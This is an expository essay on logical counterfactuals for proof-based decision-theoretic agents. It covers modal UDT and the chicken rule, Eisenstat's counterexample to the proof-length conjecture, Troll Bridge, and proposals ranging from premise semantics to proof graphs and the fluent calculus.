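An agent deciding what to do can ask what would happen if it took the ten. Someone else can ask the same question to judge whether the agent chose well, and *Third-person counterfactuals* is about this second case. Fallenstein writes Aᵢ for the sentence that the agent takes action i, and U₁, U₂ and so on for sentences that describe the outcomes from best to worst. PA must prove that exactly one A sentence is true and exactly one U sentence is true.

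By definition, action i leads to outcome j when

- GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and
- GL does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

Since none of these sentences contains an unspecified letter, GL proves one of them exactly when PA proves its translation into arithmetic. The definition is therefore about models of PA. Action i leads to outcome j if there are models where the agent takes action i, and outcome j occurs in all of them. For each action there are three possibilities.

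An action's outcome has a definite answer when GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ for exactly one j. For the chicken agent with the two bills, taking the five leads to $5 and taking the ten leads to $10. The model in which the agent takes the five is strange, but U() still runs there and returns 5.

When GL proves ¬Aᵢ, the agent takes action i in no model, so there is no model in which to check what would follow from that action. An example is the "return Low" agent, for which Soares and Fallenstein's search recommended Med. The new definition gives no answer for Med or High. Fallenstein thinks this is reasonable because, once we replace the agent's output with a constant, nothing marks which constants in the description of the universe came from the agent.

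The definition gives an ambiguous answer when GL proves neither ¬Aᵢ nor any conditional Aᵢ → Uⱼ, because the agent then takes action i in several models with different outcomes. Suppose an agent always takes the ten, and the universe pays $10 for it if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. The agent really gets $10, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the definition gives no single answer even about the action the agent takes.

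A visible failure is better than a confident wrong answer, but the definition depends on how the agent works. The definition can assess a rejected action only if PA cannot rule that action out, and PA can always do so for ordinary programs.

### Modal UDT and its optimality

Modal UDT is an agent defined in provability logic that makes choices using the same conditionals. Its search is simple:

```
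for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in a fixed order:
        if GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ: return i
return a default action
```

Here the agent applies to itself the proof-based search that Soares and Fallenstein describe. They accept that the search needs an oracle because they intend it as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical algorithm.

Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but the order of its search has much the same effect. Suppose that in the two-bill problem it considers the five before the ten. It first checks whether PA proves that taking the five leads to $10. Taking the five pays only $5, so PA could prove this only if it proved that the agent doesn't take the five. If the agent found such a proof, it would take the five. This gives F ↔ □¬F, the same formula as for the chicken agent.

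If the agent considers the ten first, it immediately finds the natural proof that the ten pays $10 and takes the ten. PA can formalize this reasoning, because the oracle only had to answer "yes". PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the five, and the definition doesn't determine what the five would have paid. So the counterfactual may be undefined even in the five-and-ten problem with an agent that chooses correctly.

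When every action has a definite outcome, modal UDT is optimal in the sense that no other action leads to a better outcome than the one it takes. The proof is short:

1. Let j be the best outcome to which any action leads, and let i be the first action in the agent's order that leads to it.
2. Suppose the search stopped before reaching this pair. It would have found a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, or that an earlier action leads to j.
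3. By assumption, GL does not refute that action, so by definition the action really would lead to that outcome. This contradicts the choice of j and i.
4. The search therefore reaches the pair, finds the proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and takes action i. Since GL proves only truths about PA, outcome j occurs.

A missing world does not harm modal UDT's choice either. If PA refutes an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome. The search therefore ends while it is still on the best outcome, and it returns an action for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets the best outcome." The agent takes that action, so it gets the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent either gets the best outcome or has no refuted actions.

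Fallenstein suggests in the comments on *Third-person counterfactuals* that when PA gives an ambiguous answer, the agent could search again in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, then in successively stronger theories of the same kind, up to some limit.

Fallenstein calls the optimality result "rather trivial", and it does assess modal UDT by the same conditionals that modal UDT uses to choose. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* uses a more independent standard, namely whether a different agent would have done better in the same situation. On any problem where the outcome provably depends only on the action, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival definable in provability logic, provided that modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. The proof system has to vary with the problem, because for any fixed agent one can write a problem that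 punishes whatever action that agent takes in it and rewards the alternative.

### Objections to playing chicken

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also doubts that an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule.

One reader of Slepnev's post proposed a less drastic alternative, in which the agent ignores refuted actions and picks the best of the rest. Vladimir_Nesov answered that if the theory proved A() = a, this agent would take a regardless of its utility, because every other action would be refuted. It would be predicting its action from the laws of nature when it should be deciding what to do. Nesov also notes that the original agent gives up only unconditional predictions of its own action, so it loses less self-knowledge than it might seem. It can still prove that if it cooperates then its opponent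 will cooperate, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on conditionals like this.

Benson-Tilsen himself partly defends playing chicken by showing that only a search order equivalent to it guarantees the best choice. He takes this as some evidence that agents who know all the logical consequences of their beliefs must severely limit their self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents who do not know them all. But the result covers agents that search for proofs, and the rule is harder to apply to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

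The fixed order of the actions can also cause trouble when there is more than one agent. For example, two chicken agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma might be identical except that one checks "defect" first and the other checks "cooperate" first. In a model where PA is inconsistent, every sentence has a "proof", so each agent takes the action it checks first, and the defector exploits the cooperator. Since PA proves only what holds in all its models, the only payoff it could prove for the first agent's defection is the payoff from exploiting the other agent. It cannot prove even that, and the first agent gives up. If both agents had used the same order, they would have cooperated.

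The most serious objection concerns what the alternative worlds contain. *Third-person counterfactuals* warns that modal UDT seems to make the wrong choice even in some universes where every action has a definite outcome. Suppose taking the five always pays $5. Taking the ten pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, in which case it pays nothing. A program that always takes the ten gets $10, because PA does not prove falsehoods, but modal UDT takes the five.

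1. Suppose PA proves T → □¬T. By the rules of the universe, PA then proves that the ten pays nothing.
2. The search ends at the latest when it finds the natural proof that the five pays $5. If the agent takes the ten, it must therefore have found a proof that the ten pays $10 or $5.
3. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for the ten, and so would have refuted T. Under the supposition in step 1, this shows that T → □¬T.
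4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T → □¬T without the supposition, and it follows that the ten pays nothing.

The agent takes the five, because if it actually took the ten, PA would have proved a falsehood. PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking it. The agent takes the ten only in models that contain a "proof" that it doesn't, and in those models the universe doesn't pay the $10. Both actions therefore have definite outcomes, $5 for the five and nothing for the ten, and by the definition the agent has chosen optimally.

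This universe is contrived, since its payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent. A stronger theory can help, depending on the search order. If modal UDT considers the ten first and searches for proofs in PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent", it proves that the ten pays $10 and takes it. If it considers the five first, it still takes the five, because even with the new axiom there are models in which the agent takes the ten and PA "proves" that it doesn't. Where the stronger theory does help, one can restate the problem with that theory in place of PA. The definition also gives no warning of this failure, although it does when an answer is ambiguous. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses an agent much like modal UDT and a universe that pays differently if PA is inconsistent.

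## Consistent alternatives that give the wrong answer

A counterfactual theory can be consistent and prove a definite payoff that is wrong. This happened in the universe where the ten pays nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it. One could attribute that error to the universe, since the payoff there depended on what PA proves about the agent. Sam Eisenstat found an example without this dependence while researchers were testing a conjecture about the lengths of proofs.

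### The proof-length conjecture

Slepnev could not say exactly what separates the "serious" conditionals from the "silly" ones, but the silly ones may have longer proofs. When an ordinary program takes the five, "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" follows from a few lines of U(), while proving "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" requires refuting A() = 10, which may involve writing out the agent's whole run.

In May 2015, during a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Garrabrant proposed the following conjecture:

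- If the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P then not Q", then Q is a real counterfactual consequence of P.

A conditional with no proof counts as having an infinitely long one, so the conjecture also covers cases where PA proves only one of the two conditionals. In those cases, the conjecture agrees with the third-person definition based on models.

Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. He did not fix a proof system or define "much shorter", and he could explain "real counterfactual consequence" only by examples. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an empty second box is a real consequence of taking both boxes, whether or not the agent takes both. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false but could not find a counterexample. They nicknamed it the "trolljecture", and *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals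 Revisited* also uses that name.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses these two programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if A() = 1 and PA is consistent: return 10
    if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    else: return 2
```

Action 2 always pays 5, so the agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 pays 10. PA is in fact consistent, so action 1 should pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0:

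1. Suppose A() = 1. By the agent's code, its search succeeded, so PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
2. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent responds to it by taking action 1. So PA proves A() = 1, and therefore also U() = 10.
3. By the code of U(), action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent. By the code of U(), the payoff is then 0.

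PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". Step 4 requires PA to prove Gödel's second theorem about itself. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sketches such a proof. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G", and PA can prove that if PA is consistent, then it does not prove G. If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do by the first theorem.

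Eisenstat applies the second theorem slightly differently, to PA with the extra axiom that A() = 1 and U() is not 0. He shows that this theory proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, that if A() = 1 then U() is not 0. In a model where PA is inconsistent, every sentence has a "proof", so the agent's search succeeds, the agent takes action 1, and U() returns 0. PA with the extra axiom A() = 1 is therefore consistent, and it gives a definite payoff of 0. Under the conjecture, the agent would really have received 0 if it had taken action 1, and the inconsistency of PA would be a real consequence of that action.

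Both answers seem wrong. U() depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent, and the one-line program "return 1" would get 10. Someone with doubts about PA might give some weight to 0 as well as to 10. Eisenstat objects that the conjecture yields certainty about the less plausible of the two.

Here one conditional has no proof at all, and a defender of the conjecture might point out that this is unusual. Eisenstat therefore limits the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The agent is now an ordinary program that returns 2, so PA refutes A() = 1 and proves both conditionals. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits in n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1, and by steps 2 to 4 PA would be inconsistent. So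 as n grows, the ratio of the right conditional's proof length to the wrong one's grows without bound.

### Reasoning from an action back to its causes

Eisenstat locates the fault in step 1, which infers from the agent's action that its proof search succeeded. The search's success causes the agent to take action 1, so the inference, though logically valid, runs from effect to cause.

Eisenstat compares this with the treatment of interventions in causal networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If someone pushes a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand, one predicts what follows by deleting the arrow from air pressure to the needle, so one does not conclude that a storm is coming. He notes that logic has no good equivalent of deleting the arrow.

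Philosophers face a similar problem with the laws of nature. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* considers someone who could bet that the actual laws are violated, but doesn't. Intuitively, they would have lost the bet, because choosing to bet would not have broken any laws. But if the laws and the past together determine that they don't bet, any world with the same past in which they do bet violates those laws. Someone who reasoned from the bet back to what must have produced it would conclude that the bettor would have won.

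A ban on all inferences from an action to other mathematical facts would be too strict. In Nesov's view, an agent in Newcomb's problem should infer the prediction from its own action. Overwriting the agent's code with a fixed action would avoid Eisenstat's problem but would fail to account for a predictor written in different code. It seems necessary to distinguish the mathematical facts that depend on the action from those the action depends on, but it isn't clear that arithmetic has such an order. According to *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, one pair of sentences would be enough to show that no causal network without loops gives the correct logical counterfactuals, if each sentence were a counterfactual consequence of the other and the two led to different counterfactual worlds.

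*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by holding the consistency of PA fixed. It adds A() = 1 and "PA is consistent" to PA as axioms. In Eisenstat's example these axioms contradict each other, so they imply every sentence, but some sentences have much shorter proofs than others. The post gives each sentence Q a score between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the shortest proof of Q is much shorter than the shortest proof of not-Q. One formula with this property divides the length of the shortest proof of not-Q by the combined length of the shortest proofs of Q and not-Q. If Q takes 100 symbols to prove and not-Q takes 900, Q scores 0.9.

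U() = 10 follows almost immediately from these premises and the code of U(). The proof of U() = 0 apparently has to use Gödel's second theorem, so it is longer. The score for 10 is then close to 1, which is the intuitive answer.

The scores are less informative when the premises lead quickly to a contradiction, because then every sentence has a fairly short proof and no score can come close to 0 or 1. This may sometimes be appropriate. A mathematician can say something about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since the theorem's proof is long, but can say very little about what would follow if a simple sum came out differently. However, the axioms of naive set theory also lead quickly to a contradiction, and mathematicians still reasoned mostly coherently with them before Russell found his paradox.

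The repair also failed, as an update to the post reports another counterexample from Eisenstat. The basic weakness is that proof length depends on how hard a fact is to derive, which has little to do with whether the action influences it. Some facts are hard to verify directly but easy to infer from what the agent does, so the backward inference has the shorter proof. The repair also required someone to know that the consistency of PA was the fact to hold fixed, so it didn't solve Goodman's puzzle about background facts.

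Proof length still has some appeal because it gives answers even about impossible suppositions. *Counterfactual Induction* uses proof length in a variant of logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Eisenstat's result as a story. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, for a utility of 10, or wade across, for a utility of 0. If the agent takes the bridge and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent looks for proofs of the utility of each action and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove.

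Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U() = −10". PA proves S as follows.

1. Suppose that PA proves S and that the agent crosses.
2. PA also proves that wading pays 0. The agent would not accept −10 when it could have 0, so it must have found a proof that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, and so it has refuted crossing. From this refutation it can prove that crossing pays 10, and it can verify that the agent responds to such a proof by crossing. PA therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
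4. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
5. This shows that if PA proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general. Making the supposition part of S, as above, avoids the problem.

The agent wades. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, when it should arguably be unsure. He doesn't object to the decision to wade, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent.

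He compares the case to the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by treating it as evidence. There, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Similarly, for the agent at the bridge, crossing would be a sign that PA is inconsistent.

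The commenter who questioned that use of Löb's theorem had earlier objected that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default whenever it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that the troll could also change, to blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent would no longer be reasoning as if it controlled the consistency of PA, but it would still reject the bridge for a circular reason. He said he had not checked the modified proof in detail.

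### Agents that can take risks

An agent that weighs probabilities might be expected to cross if it thinks PA is probably consistent. Demski's second version tests this. The agent is certain of everything PA proves and gives probability zero to everything PA refutes. It decides as follows:

```
if P(cross) = 0: cross
else if P(not cross) = 0: don't cross
else: take the action with the higher expected payoff
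      (if they are equal, don't cross)
```

The first line is a chicken rule, and the troll now blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of that line. Suppose again that PA proves S and that the agent crosses. If P(cross) were above zero, the agent would expect −10 from crossing and would not cross. So P(cross) is zero, the agent crossed because of the first line, and the troll blows up the bridge. As before, this shows that if PA proves S, then S is true, so PA proves S by Löb's theorem. The agent is then certain that crossing leads to an explosion.

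This argument does not depend on the size of the loss or on how likely the agent thinks PA is to be inconsistent. If the agent lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, it would still refuse to cross, giving up a gain of 10.

A commenter named sauer objected that an agent fairly confident of its consistency would cross, since the expected payoff is positive. Surviving, sauer added, would give the agent good outside evidence that it was consistent. Demski replied that the agent's uncertainty disappears once it sees the proof of S. A later objection was that a limited agent may never see the proof, and that Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to a limited search. Demski expects the bounded version of the theorem to cover such agents, given some further assumptions.

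Making the agent cross occasionally at random doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. *passing troll bridge* reports more cautiously that a variant of logical induction in which proved sentences immediately get probability 1 probably ends up refusing to cross, and that the standard version has a different loophole that appears to allow the same failure.

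All these agents use some form of the chicken rule. Without it, they would be vulnerable to the spurious proofs it is meant to prevent, which Demski considers much more common than trolls.

### Is the agent's inference correct?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was reasoning well. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent agent can prove. Another wrote that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is. Demski says supporters of proof-based decision theory have told him that it makes sense for the agent to think it controls the consistency of PA. He considers this the crux of the dispute.

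An onlooker who knows the first agent's code and sees it cross should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. One commenter accepted this inference but denied that the agent should use it when deciding what to do, and Demski agreed.

We can test the inference as a guide to action by looking at programs that always take the action the agent rejects. A program that always crosses the bridge gets 10, because PA is consistent, so the agent's prediction about crossing is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, a program that always takes both boxes gets $1,000, as the agent would predict by reasoning from its action to the predictor's output.

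Defenders can reply that a program that always crosses is a different agent, and that the question was what this agent would have received. But the agent that takes the $5 could be defended in the same way, since "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is also a true theorem about that agent. The cases differ because PA refutes taking the $10 but does not refute crossing, so there are models of PA in which the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. This difference does not settle the dispute, because PA is inconsistent in all of those models, and the two sides disagree about whether the agent should consider only such cases.

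Demski's own argument uses the example of a chess player who sees that endangering the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. A commenter replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day should worry about moves that attract bad players. Demski conceded that this worry is reasonable when there is an independent reason to think the move is bad. He maintained that it is unreasonable when the player thinks the move is bad only because of the expected blunders, and expects the blunders only because of the move.

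By that standard, the defenders have a good case for the agent that acts only on proofs. It can never prove that crossing is safe, so it has an independent reason to see crossing as a sign that something has gone wrong, and Demski allows that its reasoning may be sane. The agent that uses probabilities has no such reason, because it can take a calculated risk. Its certainty comes entirely from a proof that relies on how the agent would respond to that proof. That certainty leads the agent to give up 10 to avoid losing a millionth.

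In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski blocks the argument at the step from "the agent proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross". The agent may still expect a good result from crossing after proving S. One commenter found it worrying that an agent would ignore a theorem it had proved. Demski answered that any solution to Troll Bridge seems to require something like this, and that an agent's expectations about an action have to match the facts only when it takes that action.

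## Removing the agent's action from the theory

When A() is an ordinary program that returns 5, a consistent theory in which it returns 10 must drop some of PA's axioms or forbid some of its inferences, and we have to choose which ones.

### Maximal consistent remainders

The obvious policy is to give up as little of the theory as possible. Let X be a set of axioms and P a supposition that contradicts them. A maximal consistent remainder is a subset of X that is consistent with P, but would become inconsistent with P if we put back any missing axiom. We can accept "if P were true, Q would be true" when Q follows from P together with each remainder. Kratzer (1981) gives a definition of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the approach premise semantics.

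There are often several remainders. Take four statements about a match that nobody strikes:

- The match is dry.
- There is oxygen around it.
- If anyone strikes a dry match in oxygen, it lights.
- The match does not light.

Now suppose that I strike it. We can't keep all four statements, but we can keep any three, so there are four remainders. Only the remainder that drops "the match does not light" gives the usual answer, that the match lights. If we drop "the match is dry" instead, it follows that the match I struck was wet.

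Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that are "cotenable" with the supposition, and the difficulty of defining cotenability is known as Goodman's problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, logical consistency is too weak a test, because "the match does not light" is consistent with my striking it. Defining a cotenable fact as one that would still hold if I struck the match would be circular, because it uses a counterfactual to define counterfactuals.

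Most theorists now use context to interpret counterfactuals. In an example from Quine, someone discussing Caesar's brutality might say that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb. Someone discussing his choice of weapons might say that he would have used catapults. Both remarks can be reasonable because each conversation indicates which facts about Caesar to keep. A program comparing its own actions has no such conversation, so its designer has to specify in the formalism which facts to keep.

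### The receipt

Suppose that a machine prints a receipt for the agent's choice. Let A be the amount the agent takes and R the amount on the receipt. Besides the ordinary facts about numbers, which we keep fixed, the theory has three axioms:

- A = 5
- R = A
- R = 5

To work out what the receipt would have shown if the agent had taken the ten, we suppose A = 10, which rules out the axiom A = 5. The other two axioms, R = A and R = 5, can't both stay, because together they imply A = 5. One remainder keeps R = A, so the receipt shows 10. The other keeps R = 5, so the machine has printed the wrong amount.

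The axiom R = 5 is redundant, since it follows from A = 5 and R = A. If we delete it before supposing a different value for A, we get only the sensible answer, in which R changes with A. But R = A is also redundant, since it follows from A = 5 and R = 5. If we delete that axiom instead, we get only the misprint, in which R stays 5.

| Axioms at the start | What remains when A = 10 | Amount on the receipt |
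|---|---|---|
| A = 5, R = A, R = 5 | either R = A or R = 5 | 10 or 5 |
| A = 5, R = A | R = A | 10 |
| A = 5, R = 5 | R = 5 | 5 |

All three lists prove the same theorems and have the same models, so the answer depends on how we wrote the theory down. Jackson (1989), in *On the Semantics of Counterfactuals*, discusses how logically equivalent theories can have different counterfactual consequences, and develops a semantics in which they always agree. But a semantics that treats the three lists alike can't use the difference between a rule linking the receipt to the choice and a record of the receipt's contents.

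Starting from all the theorems also avoids depending on the choice of axioms, but it gives only conclusions that already follow from the supposition. Kratzer's definition similarly starts from every proposition that is true in the world. The problem is that the theorems include all the material conditionals with false "if" clauses. From A = 5, for example, the theory proves "if A = 10, then R = 77". That conditional is consistent with A = 10, so some remainder contains it, and together with A = 10 that remainder implies R = 77. The same argument works for any other amount, so this approach doesn't determine what amount would be on the receipt.

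The same choice arises when the starting point is a set of probabilities. In an example from *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, you guess heads and a coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. This holds the coin's result fixed. If we instead hold fixed that the guess and the result differ, the coin would have landed heads. With real coins, we can use a causal model to decide which to hold fixed. The post points out that logical induction provides only a joint probability distribution, which gives no reason to prefer either one.

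### Why arithmetic is harder

In the receipt example, the agent's action was an axiom that we could cross out. PA has no axiom "A() = 5". The equation follows from the axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, which also prove the output of every other program that halts.

Even in simple arithmetic, it is hard to change one result and leave the others alone. Suppose we want 2 + 2 to equal 5.

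1. Grouping doesn't affect a sum, so 1 + (1 + 2) = (1 + 1) + 2 = 2 + 2 = 5.
2. Only 4 gives 5 when we add it to 1, so 1 + 2 = 4.
3. By the same reasoning, 1 + (0 + 2) = (1 + 0) + 2 = 1 + 2 = 4, so 0 + 2 = 3.
4. But adding zero changes nothing, so 0 + 2 = 2.

To avoid the contradiction, we have to give up a general law, such as the one about grouping or the one about zero. Each of these laws applies to every sum, so we can't give one up just for 2 + 2.

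A program's output is not isolated either. For A() to output 10, some step of its run has to come out differently, and the rule for that step also governs the run of U(), which we need to calculate the payoff.

Looking for remainders among the axioms of PA leads to the same trouble. The weak theory Q already proves both A() = 5 and the true payoff, U() = 5, so any remainder that proves the axioms of Q proves both results too. Adding A() = 10 then gives the agent two outputs, and the payoff it actually got is still a theorem. A remainder too weak to prove the axioms of Q lacks some basic arithmetic. For example, without the axiom that x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, the other axioms don't determine even the value of 2 + 2, and they are little use for predicting what a program will do.

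It is hard to make an exception for A() alone, because a number that codes a run of A() is an ordinary number, and the laws of addition apply to all numbers regardless of whether they code runs of programs.

### Proofs as paths

Deleting axioms damages too much of the theory, so we could keep them and interfere with the proofs instead. That requires a way to represent how one statement leads to another. Donald Hobson proposed one in a series of posts, *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, where proving a theorem means finding a path through an infinite graph of statements.

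Each point in the maze is a sentence. Two points are connected if a single rule turns one sentence into the other, and every rule replaces some expression with an equivalent one. For example, P is interchangeable with "not not P", and "P or not P" is interchangeable with ⊤, a sentence that is trivially true. Connections run in both directions because equivalence is symmetric. A proof of a sentence is a path from ⊤ to that sentence.

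Inferences in ordinary logic often combine two premises, as when we infer Q from P and "if P then Q". Hobson's rules start from a single sentence, so he joins the lines of a proof with "and". For example, "P and (if P then Q)" is equivalent to "P and Q". Once the desired theorem appears, we copy it and run the earlier steps backward on everything except the copy. This turns the rest back into ⊤, which we can drop, leaving only the theorem.

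In the graph for PA, the theorems lie in one connected region with ⊤, and the sentences that PA refutes lie in another with the contradiction ⊥. The sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes are in neither region. So for our agent, A() = 5 is in the region of ⊤ and A() = 10 is in the region of ⊥.

Hobson also worried that an answer might depend on an arbitrary choice of formalism. He defined when two systems of rules are trivial variants of each other, and suggested considering all the equivalent systems while giving more weight to simpler ones. He hoped this would lead to a measure similar to proof length but less arbitrary, but he didn't get as far as defining a counterfactual.

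A causal network has arrows that show which nodes to recompute after we change one, but Hobson's graph has no arrows. A comment on *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* suggests getting them from a theorem prover. We run a particular prover and draw an arrow to each theorem from the sentences used in the first proof the prover finds. When we deny a theorem, only theorems downstream of it may change. The arrows can't form a loop, because a first proof uses only sentences that came earlier. But the order depends on which prover we use. Given the receipt axioms R = A and R = 5, a prover could derive A = 5, which would put the agent's choice downstream of its own receipt.

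### Cutting every path

In the post *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, Bunthut uses Hobson's graph without arrows, aiming to stop a reasoner from "outthinking the counterfactual" by supposing that A() is not 5 and then working out from the code that it is.

Changing a single sentence would not achieve this. If we deny A() = 5 but leave "it is not the case that A() is not 5" untouched, every conclusion we wanted to block follows from the double negation. Bunthut therefore changes a whole set of sentences at once:

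1. Take a sentence e, whose truth under the supposition is the question. For our agent, it could be U() = 5.
2. Choose a set C of other sentences such that every path from ⊤ to e goes through at least one of them. C must contain nothing superfluous, so leaving out any part of it would open a path to e.
3. Let B be the set of sentences that we can still prove without going through C.
4. For each sentence in C, decide whether to keep it or replace it with its negation. Connect the resulting sentences directly to ⊤, so that they serve as new starting points.
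5. Block every step from a sentence in B to a sentence in C, or to one whose negation is in C.
6. If we can now reach e without being able to reach ⊥, then e would have been true. If we can reach not-e without being able to reach ⊥, then e would have been false.

Step 5 prevents the old facts from being proved again. If a forbidden step applied a rule to particular expressions, Bunthut forbids applying that rule to those expressions anywhere, not just at that connection in the graph. This is presumably because one could otherwise repeat the step inside a longer sentence.

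This construction keeps the axioms but removes some valid inference steps, which is the only reason the graph avoids explosion. In ordinary logic, the negated sentences would immediately contradict the axioms, so no model could make all of them true. The result is therefore not a consistent theory in the usual sense, and we can't use the completeness theorem to find a world that it describes.

Bunthut thinks a method like this could explain why logical inductors often give sensible answers about logical counterfactuals when run only briefly. If the supposition is closer to the conclusion than the axioms are, the inductor probably finds the path from the supposition first. With more time, it would also find the independent proof of what is actually true. Cutting all the paths would remove that proof permanently.

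The definition so far covers questions of the form "if all these sentences had these truth values, would e be true?" But an agent asks about one sentence, such as A() = 10. To get from that sentence to an answer, we need a rule for choosing C and deciding which of its members to negate. Bunthut has no such rule and writes, "This is where I'm stuck for now." Solving this would require finding which choices give an answer, perhaps narrowing them down by considering the game the agent is playing, and then proving that all the remaining choices give the same answer. Bunthut also allows that the supposition may not determine a unique answer, in which case the question would need more context.

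The missing rule matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem. Let e be "the second box is full". Some proofs of e go through the predictor's code without mentioning A(), so C has to include sentences about the predictor. We then have to decide whether to negate those sentences along with the ones about the agent, which is what people disagree about in Newcomb's problem. Bunthut's graph lets us write down either decision precisely but gives no grounds for making one, so we still face Goodman's problem, now as the problem of where to cut.

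In the comments, a user named Darmani described getting stuck on similar problems while writing a paper about counterfactuals in logics for programming languages. Darmani thought Bunthut was worrying too much about superficial features of the formalism, particularly inferences with several premises. A hypergraph, in which one connection can join more than two points, would represent such inferences directly, or one could combine the premises into a single sentence.

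Bunthut replied that the difficulty was keeping the two sides of the cut separate, not representing such inferences. With single-premise rules, everything beyond the cut has to come from sentences that passed through it. A rule with two premises could take one from the changed sentences and the other from B, and it isn't clear that the two sides would then stay separate.

Darmani had also recommended a paper by computer scientists that used models for a similar problem. Bunthut objected that having a model is "a holistic property of the formal system", whereas a logical counterfactual is meant to break a few things without destroying the rest. The paper's definition of belief assumes that after one departure from a known strategy there will be no others. Bunthut imagined applying this assumption to a system that derives theorems. The first time the system was about to derive X, it would derive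 not-X instead. It would then go on reasoning correctly, soon derive X by another route, and contradict itself.

This objection also applies to the search for a consistent counterfactual theory, because any such theory has a model. But giving up models means losing the guarantee that our suppositions are jointly consistent. Bunthut's construction guarantees something weaker, that the permitted steps don't reach ⊥.

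### Theories that mark what may change

Researchers who formalize reasoning about physical actions face the same problem and have working solutions. Thielscher's *A Theory of First-Order Counterfactual Reasoning* uses the fluent calculus, a logical language in which each changeable fact holds or fails in a particular situation. Adding "the gun was not loaded" to a theory containing "the gun was loaded" produces a contradiction. Thielscher instead treats the supposition as a special action, Modify, that leads from the actual situation to a new one where the gun is not loaded. The two statements are then compatible because they describe different situations.

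We still have to work out what else is different in the new situation. Thielscher considers a circuit with a light that is on exactly when both of its switches are closed. Switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed, and the light is off. If switch 1 were closed, the light would be on. But the rule about the light also permits another possibility, that the light would stay off and switch 2 would be open. These two possibilities correspond to the two remainders in the receipt example.

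Thielscher chooses between them with an influence relation, a list of which facts can directly affect which others. Here, each switch can affect the light, and nothing can affect a switch. From this list and the rule about the light, a procedure generates the statement that closing switch 1 turns the light on if switch 2 is closed, but not the statement that closing switch 1 opens switch 2 if the light is off. Thielscher says the rule alone can't distinguish real effects from its other logical consequences, so whoever describes the circuit has to specify what can affect what.

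Thielscher's theory also allows counterfactuals in both directions. If a mechanical link forces the two switches into the same position, moving either one would move the other. This looks useful for an agent and a predictor whose outputs have to match.

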